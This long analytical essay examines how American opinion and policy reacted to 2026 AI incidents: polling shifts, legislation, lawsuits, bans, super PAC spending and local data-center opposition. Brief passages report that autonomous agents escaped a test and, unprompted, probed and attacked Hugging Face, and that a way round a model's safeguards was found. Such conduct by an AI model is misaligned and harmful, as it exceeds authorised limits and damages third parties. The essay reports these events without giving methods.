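
The warnings came from inside the industry. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to slow down automated AI development. By mid-September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The day it published that article, the newspaper also reported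 that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the break-in.

By the criteria in Kasperson and colleagues (1988), these events should have alarmed people a great deal. People take waste migrating out of a hazardous site as a sign that the managers are not in control, and agents getting out of a test look much the same. They take an official's resignation on grounds of conscience as a sign that the managers are hiding something, and a protest letter from 1,100 employees is a milder sign of that. There was also a dispute, since President Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction, and a familiar image in the film *Terminator*. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the film and said he had no way to control where AI was going.

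Other conditions favored a weak reaction. Neither break-in killed anybody. A message board for software offers little to film, and the incidents lacked the vivid images that, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, make a catastrophe easy to imagine. Most people's own experience of AI was also uneventful, and half of Americans had already used it to look something up.

### The polls before and after July

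Quinnipiac University offers the best comparison because it asked Americans three times whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and 53% in September 2026 (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If both 2026 polls had similar sampling error, the true change between them could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. That range would allow for a small effect but rule out a ten-point jump like the one in AAA's measure of fear after the Uber crash.

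Responses to questions about pace support the same conclusion, though less reliably because different pollsters asked the questions. The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too quickly was nearly the same in Pew's February survey and in the AP-NORC poll that Labow reported in October.

Poll numbers on human extinction from AI rose sharply between early summer and September, but the questions also changed. In the poll for The Argument that Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of voters said in early summer that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In September, a POLITICO poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and in Quinnipiac's poll 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A person who puts the chance at 5% could truthfully say that extinction is unlikely,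 that the risk is moderate and that it concerns them. Because of the different wording, that person would count as calm in early summer and alarmed in September even if their view hadn't changed.

| Subject | Before the July break-in | After it |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac University, March 19–23, 1,397 adults) | 53% (Quinnipiac University, published September 30, 1,202 adults) |
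| AI is moving too quickly | 63% (Pew, February, 5,119 adults) | 64% (Labow, September 24–28, 2,140 adults) |
| AI could end humanity | 27% call it likely (Jain, May 29–June 3, 3,008 registered voters) | 63% see at least a moderate risk (The Express Tribune, September 13–15, 2,064 adults); 73% are concerned (Quinnipiac University) |

The answers a poll offers matter as much as its question. POLITICO's pollster offered two options, and 48% chose to pause development because AI is "good enough", while 31% chose to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, also reported that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. So perhaps three in ten Americans want a halt,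 but nearly five in ten will choose one if the poll doesn't offer slowing down as an option.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026, Our World in Data) compares five recent surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though many people chose a neutral answer when one was offered. In Pew's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The surveys give a fairly good measure of opinion in the United States, but they can't show whether the incidents changed it. That would require asking the same question before and after the incidents.

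### Direction, strength and salience

An incident can make people feel more strongly about AI without changing how many expect it to do more harm than good. Suppose 55 people in 100 expect more harm than good, and an incident raises the number of them who feel strongly from 15 to 30. A poll that asks only whether people expect more harm or more good will show 55 both before and after the incident, although the number of people who might write to a politician has doubled.

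On some questions, support for AI safety measures also had little room to grow. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, before the break-in. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of them wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if that slowed development. These are different questions from very different pollsters, but an incident can't add many supporters if almost everybody already agrees.

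There are some signs that concern about AI grew stronger. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of September 18 to 21, reports a rise that Quinnipiac did not find. In the YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Quinnipiac's results are weak evidence of the same change. In March, 38% were very concerned about AI in general, and in September, 38% were very concerned that it could threaten human survival, a narrower and more extreme possibility. The more extreme question would be expected to get fewer of the strongest answers, so the equal figures may reflect a rise in concern. But a question about survival may invite stronger answers, and without a March figure for that question, it is unclear whether concern rose.

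AI had low salience before the incidents, though in June 74% of the AI Policy Institute's sample expected it to become a more important political issue. In the November midterms, voters focused on data centers, a local grievance that had been growing before any agent escaped. Voters who did care about agents had nobody obvious to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own side was better equipped to handle AI.

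The incidents also don't seem to have changed which danger people fear most. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, two months after hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about autonomous agents doing so. Earlier surveys also found that people worried most about harms caused by humans, but none asked the same question, so they can't confirm that the ranking stayed the same.

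### What else could explain the movement

Most of the change in these polls came before the incidents. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points, or about a point a month. Had that continued, it would have reached about 61% in September instead of 53%. The share couldn't have kept rising at that rate forever, but anyone who thinks the incidents turned Americans against AI has to explain why the rise stopped just as they happened. The earlier rise also came more from people forming an opinion than from people changing theirs, since the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good fell by only four.

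In Australia, too, concern about AI rose before the public learned of the Medicare breach. Charles Lyons-Jones of the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, reports that 64% of Australians say the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, up from 52% in 2024. The institute had published the figure by June 2026, and news of the breach came out in September, so the increase can't be a reaction to it.

Longer trends make the recent rise look less dramatic. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when ChatGPT became widely known. It then stayed between 50% and 52% through late June 2026. So the largest shift in the series followed a popular product and a wave of publicity, not an accident. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share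 who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. If Gallup is right, Quinnipiac started its series when concern was unusually low, and part of its 11-point rise was a return to 2023 levels. Gallup gives no field dates, so its 2026 figure can't be used to judge the effect of the incidents.

Worry about jobs is the best candidate explanation for why opinion of AI worsened in 2025 and early 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same eleven months, more than the rise in expected harm. In Gallup's polls, both worries grew among adults under 30 from 2025 to 2026. The share who saw more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%, the largest increase of any age group, and the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%. The same pattern would appear if young people had turned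 against AI for some other reason and then answered every question about it more negatively. That is a real possibility, given the general unease that Travis M. found behind particular worries. But the timing of the job figures fits the change in opinion, unlike the timing of the break-ins.

The effect of the September warnings is harder to separate from that of the incidents, because all the September polls came after both. Party differences offer a clue. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. The latest figures are 61% and 44%. An alarming event that everyone hears about should worry both groups at least a little, but if people follow their own leaders, the groups should split as these did, because Trump played down the danger. Kasperson and colleagues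 expected something similar once a risk becomes a political issue. However, the split could have opened at any time in those three years, and concern was not confined to one side. In POLITICO's poll, 60% of Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's.

People seem to believe AI executives more than usual when they warn of danger. About half of POLITICO's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible because an executive who says his product might kill everyone appears to be speaking against his own interest. Conversely, Kasperson and colleagues noted that the public discounted the nuclear industry's reassuring press releases. A company that has issued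 warnings may be unable to withdraw them later, since, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg put it, it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and American opinion of AI is unusually negative. In a Gallup poll of 37 countries, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In most of the world, news of the same break-in may have reached a public with a much more positive view of AI.

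### An experiment that would settle it

A survey experiment could isolate the effect of an incident. Researchers would give a random half of the participants a short, accurate account of the Hugging Face break-in and the other half an unrelated story, then ask everyone whether they support a pause, mandatory testing or a ban on autonomous agents. Random assignment would make job worries and party loyalties about equal in the two groups. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments come closest, but their headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk in general. Nobody appears to have published a version with the incidents of 2026.

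It would need a large sample. If about half of the participants support a pause anyway, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points at the usual level of confidence, each group needs

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570 \text{ people,}$$

or more than 3,000 altogether. Two additions would make it more useful. Some participants should read that the company had kept the breach quiet for three months, as happened in Australia, to test whether concealment does more damage than the breach. And the researchers should question everyone again a month later, since a reaction that has vanished by then would hardly survive the time it takes to pass a law. Participants who already knew about the break-in would dilute the effect, so the best time to run such a study is soon after an incident that few people have heard of.

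## How public opinion turns into limits

Public reaction to an incident usually fades before legislators can pass a law, which is one reason majorities often don't get the policies they tell pollsters they want. Political scientists have spent decades measuring how often majorities get their way, and under what conditions.

### When policy follows opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy did not change in a third of the cases. When it did, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, compared with half expected by chance. For opinion shifts of 20 points or more, the share was about nine in ten. Quinnipiac found an 11-point rise in the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good, which is a middling shift by that standard.

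Martin Gilens and Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which examined 1,779 policy proposals from 1981 to 2002. Once the study accounted for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups, the wishes of average earners made almost no difference to whether a proposal was adopted. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals, which leaves few cases for separating their influence. That dispute doesn't affect another finding, that even proposals with about 80% public support became policy within four years only 43% of the time.

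This bias toward doing nothing comes partly from the way legislatures work. Suppose a federal bill needs the approval of a committee in each chamber of Congress, then of each full chamber, then of the president, and has a 70% chance at each stage. Its overall chance is

$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%,$$

because its opponents need to win only once. Inertia of this kind protects whatever the law already allows. American companies need no license to train a model, so training continues if Congress does nothing. A data center usually does need a permit, so there the same inertia can help the people who object.

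A majority is more likely to get the policy it wants when the public pays attention to the issue. Paul Burstein's research review, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), found that opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the relationships researchers had tested, and more strongly when the issue was salient. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, found that state law on 39 policies matched majority opinion only about half the time, and that salience was among the strongest influences on whether it did. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) examined the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Voters ignored the subject, and managers, who knew it well and cared a great deal, mostly got the rules they wanted.

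Until recently, AI was what Culpepper calls a quiet issue, one that gets little public attention. In late 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues expected the technology lobby and the Trump administration to settle American AI policy between them unless a mass movement emerged.

A visible event can change that for a while. John Kingdon interviewed about 250 people in and around the federal government for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that a "policy window" opens when officials recognize a problem, a proposal is ready and the political mood is favorable, and that it soon closes. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska is a standard example. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the spill, and passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of it. A disaster for which nobody had prepared a proposal might have led to much less.

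### State and federal law

In California, a popular proposal to regulate AI became law only in a weaker form. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test for severe dangers and keep the ability to shut a model down. The governor vetoed it after heavy industry lobbying. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, which the public can't see. SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a model, so its effect on deployment so far is mostly paperwork. New York followed with the RAISE Act.

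By the autumn of 2026, Washington had some of the conditions for a policy window. The July break-in at Hugging Face had given lawmakers a problem to address, and there were many proposals, but the political mood was the obstacle. In mid-September, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged agreement on a federal law almost unimaginable that year, and Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. On September 29, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

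Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already complained in June that legislation "moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30 he proposed a more detailed law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an analysis aimed partly at investors, explains how they would work:

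1. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when its training or internal use begins, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank examiners do.
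4. A company would have to wait before using a new model to build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the period as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun with 14.
5. A qualified agency would hold back models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer.

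Parekh points out that the power to block training and the capability thresholds together come close to a license to train. Inaction would then block training instead of allowing it, since a company would need approval to go ahead. This is also the part of the plan that bears most directly on catastrophic capabilities.

The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that big developers can spread the fixed cost of audits over a single family of models, while the many small firms that adapt models for business customers can't. This is a fair objection to rules that apply to everyone, but a much weaker one to rules that apply only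 to frontier models. Safety advocates answer that small models are dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify, which makes it harder to exempt them.

Other critics trust Anthropic less than they trust its message. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, and warned that it could close the window on stronger rules. Kingdon's account makes that fear reasonable, since a weak law lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety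 bill after a safety backlash*.

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The new Congress may do more, since Democrats will control both chambers from January and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill. The bill will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The federal government can act much faster. In June 2026 Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic, reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the Commerce Department responded by barring Anthropic from serving that model and the stronger Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) recounts that the department lifted the ban within weeks, after Anthropic promised to look for such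 weaknesses and fix them. Public opinion had little to do with the ban, though no other American limit in 2026 took a frontier model away from all its users so quickly.

### Courts

A plaintiff with a case can sue without majority support or public attention to the issue. A judge can order a company to stop doing something or to pay, and the prospect of either can push it to settle.

On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites documented cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, according to *OpenAI, Google,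 Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). Few other attempts to limit AI target training directly. The suit is unlikely to succeed, because a judge would have to halt a whole industry under a general consumer law, based largely on harms that haven't happened yet. The companies' warnings may be more useful to plaintiffs in narrower cases, as proof that a company knew of a danger.

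California's own suit is narrower. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Courts are used to judging cases like this one, about something that has already happened to an identifiable victim. By early December, neither suit had changed what any company trains or sells, and a final judgment could take years. Before then, lawsuits can make companies hand over internal documents and give insurers and investors a reason to ask questions.

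### Institutions, customers and withdrawn features

Schools can ban AI without waiting for a legislature. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026), the two largest American districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, New York City for elementary and middle schools and Los Angeles, for the time being, for all students. A school ban takes effect almost at once, but students can still use chatbots on their phones outside school. It is also easy to undo. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and dropped the policy four months later.

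Customers can act even faster, but so far they have mostly moved from one company to another. In April 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo said it would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Angry users deleted the app and filled its social media pages with complaints. Daily users in the next quarter were still 40% higher than a year earlier, though this was at the low end of the company's forecast, and Duolingo kept using AI. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply the US military, just after the government had fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app roughly quadrupled in a day, according to the data firm Sensor Tower, and Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. The backlash did little to limit AI because it hurt OpenAI but helped a rival AI company.

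Public opinion has limited AI more effectively when companies have withdrawn features. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. More families sued, regulators opened inquiries and senators proposed a ban on companion chatbots for minors. A year after the first suit, the company announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. By its own count, they made up less than a tenth of its users, so it had relatively little business to lose.

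Governments reacted within weeks to the sexual deepfakes that people made with Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot in January 2026. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. Both countries had restored access by early February. The company gave up a feature that earned little money and caused it a lot of trouble, but left the underlying model unchanged.

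The table compares the routes. The entries for speed run from the event or proposal that started the pressure.

| Route | Speed | What it has reached | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law | A year or more | Disclosure by large developers, including some about internal use | A new law, or a federal override |
| Federal law | Nothing yet on frontier training | Could reach training and internal deployment | Another act of Congress |
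| Federal order | Weeks | Two frontier models, for all users | A letter from the department |
| Courts | Months to file, often years to decide | Mostly products that have harmed someone | An appeal or a settlement |
| School bans | Days to months | Students, mainly at school | A decision by the district |
| Customers | Days | One company's sales | Users drift back |
| Withdrawn features | Weeks to a year | One feature, sometimes for one age group | A decision by the company |

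The public can act quickly to limit AI products and their use by particular groups, but the ways it could limit training are slow or depend on officials who needn't consult it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Both say they acted for safety reasons. Public alarm may have made the decisions easier to defend to investors, but no law compelled them, and either company can reverse its decision without telling anybody.

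### Money in the midterms

The industry prepared for a fight over these laws by funding super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest in AI, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. It started with $140 million, with reported gifts of $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Its rival Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

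Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then pulled back. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest such effort was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline."

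This poor record is weaker evidence of the public's power than it looks. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio race. Most of the Republicans supported by either AI network also lost, including those backed by the network that wants more regulation, so a good year for Democrats explains much of the result. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centers helped produce that good year, which would make public opinion partly responsible for the losses. Election results alone can't separate the effect of that anger from the other causes of the Democrats' good year.

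An industry can also shape a law without winning elections. White describes a strategy of giving small sums to near-certain winners, which earns goodwill with people who will sit on the relevant committees. Culpepper's argument also applies to the details of a bill, because voters may care about AI and still never hear which tests count, who is qualified to run them or how capable a model has to be before the rules apply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that a framework OpenAI published in June described how federal law would override the states in far more detail than it described the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rules would need to work.

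### Overriding the states

Federal override, or preemption, matters because states have passed most American AI laws so far. If Congress preempted those laws and put nothing strong in their place, opponents of regulation would have to win only in Washington instead of in all fifty states.

In 2025 the Senate considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei objected that AI would change too fast for a ten-year ban, which might leave regulators with no oversight. After state officials from both parties also objected, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Parekh notes that states run by both parties kept legislating.

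Preemption without a substitute has failed in Congress, and the dispute is now over what the substitute should contain. Leading the Future wants federal rules that replace state ones. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, which states could exceed in most areas. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's position in June was that state rules should stand unless Congress passes something at least as strict as the company's own proposal. A strong federal law could limit AI much more than any state law can, because a company couldn't escape it by moving to another state. But if Congress passed a weak law that also overrode state rules, the public would have fewer ways to object than it has now.

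### Rivalry with China

The main argument against national limits is that China will build the most powerful AI if America slows down. Trump relies on this argument, and Amodei accepts part of it. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build such AI first. He wants his plan accompanied by talks with China and chip export controls.

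The argument that America must compete with China works because a voter who finds American AI too risky may find Chinese AI riskier still, and so support a faster pace than she would like. But few people think China gains an advantage when Los Angeles keeps chatbots out of its classrooms, or when X stops its AI from undressing strangers in photos. Rivalry therefore protects training and internal deployment, the activities that matter most for catastrophic risk, but gives little protection to products that people dislike. An agreement with China that both sides could verify would remove most of the argument's force, but so far the two governments have set up only a hotline for reporting incidents.

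### Using what one disapproves of

The strongest objection to the claim that public tolerance limits AI deployment is that people keep using AI. Chatbot use among American adults grew quickly while opinion was souring. If disapproval were holding back use, growth should at least have slowed, but OpenAI gained about 300 million weekly users between the February boycott and September. So public tolerance is not what limits consumer chatbots in general, though it may limit data centers or particular features.

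One reply is that people did not choose much of the AI they use. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, whom Sledge interviewed, blames the backlash partly on the "inescapability of AI systems that no one asked for". Platformer makes a similar point about work, where executives are consistently keener on AI than their employees. This explains the use of AI summaries above search results and of software that employers require well. It explains less well the use of chatbots that people open on their own phones, which is a large part of what the surveys count.

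People can each choose freely and still all end up worse off. Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues tested this for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept it. But they would have paid about $28 to have everybody at their college, including themselves, give it up. The app was worth something to the average student only because others were on it. An observer who looked only at downloads would have concluded that students were happy with it.

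Chatbots may work the same way for a student whose classmates hand in AI-polished essays, or a freelancer whose competitors use AI to work twice as fast. They probably don't for someone asking about a rash, who benefits whether or not anyone else uses a chatbot. Running the same experiment on chatbots would show how much of the demand comes from each kind of use. If the trap is common, people should welcome rules that bind everyone at once, such as a school ban, even while they use the product themselves. If it is rare, a broad ban would take away something voters value.

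There is already a small sign that restricting AI can upset its users. When the Commerce Department lifted its ban on Fable 5, heavy users celebrated, and programmers then complained that the new safeguards sent some of their coding work to a weaker model. These were enthusiasts, and most Americans probably never noticed that the model was gone. But as use grows, more people would notice a ban, so it becomes harder to pass the longer its supporters wait.

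## Data centers, where public opposition already limits AI

Data centers are the part of AI that people can most easily refuse, and Americans rejected many of them in 2026. The noise, land use and strain on the power grid stay near the building, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. A ban on chatbots would take a useful tool away from many voters, but residents who keep a data center out of their county can still use chatbots that run in other states.

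### How residents stop a project

Opponents can stop a data center by blocking any one of the approvals it needs, which usually come from several public bodies. A town may have to annex the land, and its council has to rezone it if the current rules allow only farms or houses. A planning commission reviews the design. The utility has to promise enough electricity, and a state commission may have to approve new power lines and decide which customers will pay for them. Many projects also depend on a tax break, which takes another vote.

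In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments planned a 250-megawatt campus of six buildings, each about 70 feet tall, on about 190 acres. Residents protested, signed petitions and complained at public meetings about water, air quality and cost. The company withdrew its annexation and rezoning applications early in 2026, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026). The company blamed changes to the zoning ordinance that had delayed construction, so the residents may have won partly by slowing the process.

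A small group of opponents can be enough to block a data center because hardly anyone else takes part in local decisions. In a township with 3,000 registered voters and a turnout of 30%, 451 votes decide a referendum. Even fewer people attend planning meetings, and those who do may have come only for the data center. In a national election, most of the same opponents vote on other issues.

If a council approves a project anyway, residents of many states can collect signatures for a referendum to reverse the decision, or for a recall election to remove the officials who made it. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, lists recalls that grew out of data center fights. Residents can also change the rules for future projects. According to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided in April 2026, after unwanted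 construction, that certain tax incentives would need their approval. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the group No Janesville Data Center petitioned for a similar rule after a developer proposed an 800-megawatt, $8 billion campus on the site of a former General Motors plant. The initiative would require a public vote on any project there costing more than $450 million, according to the elections website Ballotpedia (2026).

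Voters have also targeted utility regulators. Georgia elects the five members of its Public Service Commission, which oversees electricity rates. Republicans had controlled it for decades when Democrats won two seats in 2025 special elections, in which anger over power bills and data centers played a large part. Democrats won a third seat, and the majority, in November 2026, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

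Local opposition doesn't always stop a project. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that developers are suing to overturn refusals and have won some of the cases. Construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after a local vote against it. Towns also can't block projects outside their borders. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, but Superior has no say over Hermantown, which is in Minnesota.

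### Less welcome than a reactor

In a March survey by Gallup (2026), 48% of Americans strongly opposed a data center for AI in their area and 23% somewhat opposed one, while 20% were somewhat in favor and 7% strongly in favor. Gallup modeled the question on one it has long asked about nuclear power plants, and in the same survey 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area. Opposition to a nearby nuclear plant peaked at 63% in 2001, as Gizmodo pointed out. A June poll by Heatmap Pro also found that about seven in ten Americans opposed a data center near their homes.

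The benefits and burdens of each facility are a more likely explanation for these answers than dread, which should have made the reactor less welcome because people don't expect a data center to melt down. A nuclear plant supplies electricity and employs hundreds of people for decades. A typical AI data center may use as much electricity as 100,000 homes. In *When a Data Center Comes to Town* (2026), Morgan Stanley economist Sarah Wolfe describes a Virginia data center that supports more than 1,500 workers during construction and about 50 afterward, and she considers even 50 high for a data center. Property taxes can offset some of these drawbacks, unless the town has already waived them to attract the project.

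Opposition has also grown quickly. The share of Americans who oppose a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). These levels aren't comparable with Gallup's, because the questions differ and only 2% of Gallup's respondents had no opinion. The rise within Politico's own series is better evidence than any single figure. Election campaigning probably accounts for part of it. Politico counted 579 advertisements that mentioned data centers in closely fought races. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them. But Gallup had already found 71% opposed in March, long before the campaign reached its height, so the advertisers were mostly exploiting an attitude that already existed.

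### Counting the stopped projects

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, which sells detailed versions of its reports. Data Center Watch counts projects that local opposition "blocked or delayed". Relae, which also tracks community opposition, counts only projects that stopped. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives Relae's figures for the third quarter.

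| Period | Who counted | What it includes | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

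The table's figures peak in the first quarter of 2026. The drop in the last row is mostly due to Relae leaving out delays, and by its own count stopped projects more than doubled from seven in the same quarter of 2025. The second-quarter drop is real within Data Center Watch's series, and new opposition groups also formed much more slowly. The total rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of the year, but 凤凰网's *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives only 843 for the second-quarter report. The movement may have run out of new places to organize, or developers may have begun to avoid the places most likely to refuse them.

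"Blocked or delayed" covers both cancelled projects and delayed ones, which cost their owners money but may still open. Fortune reported that cancellations, counted separately using Heatmap Pro's data, rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Compared with Data Center Watch's totals, these cancellations amount to about half of the projects affected in 2025 and a little over a quarter of those affected in early 2026. The 2026 share could still rise as developers give up on stalled projects.

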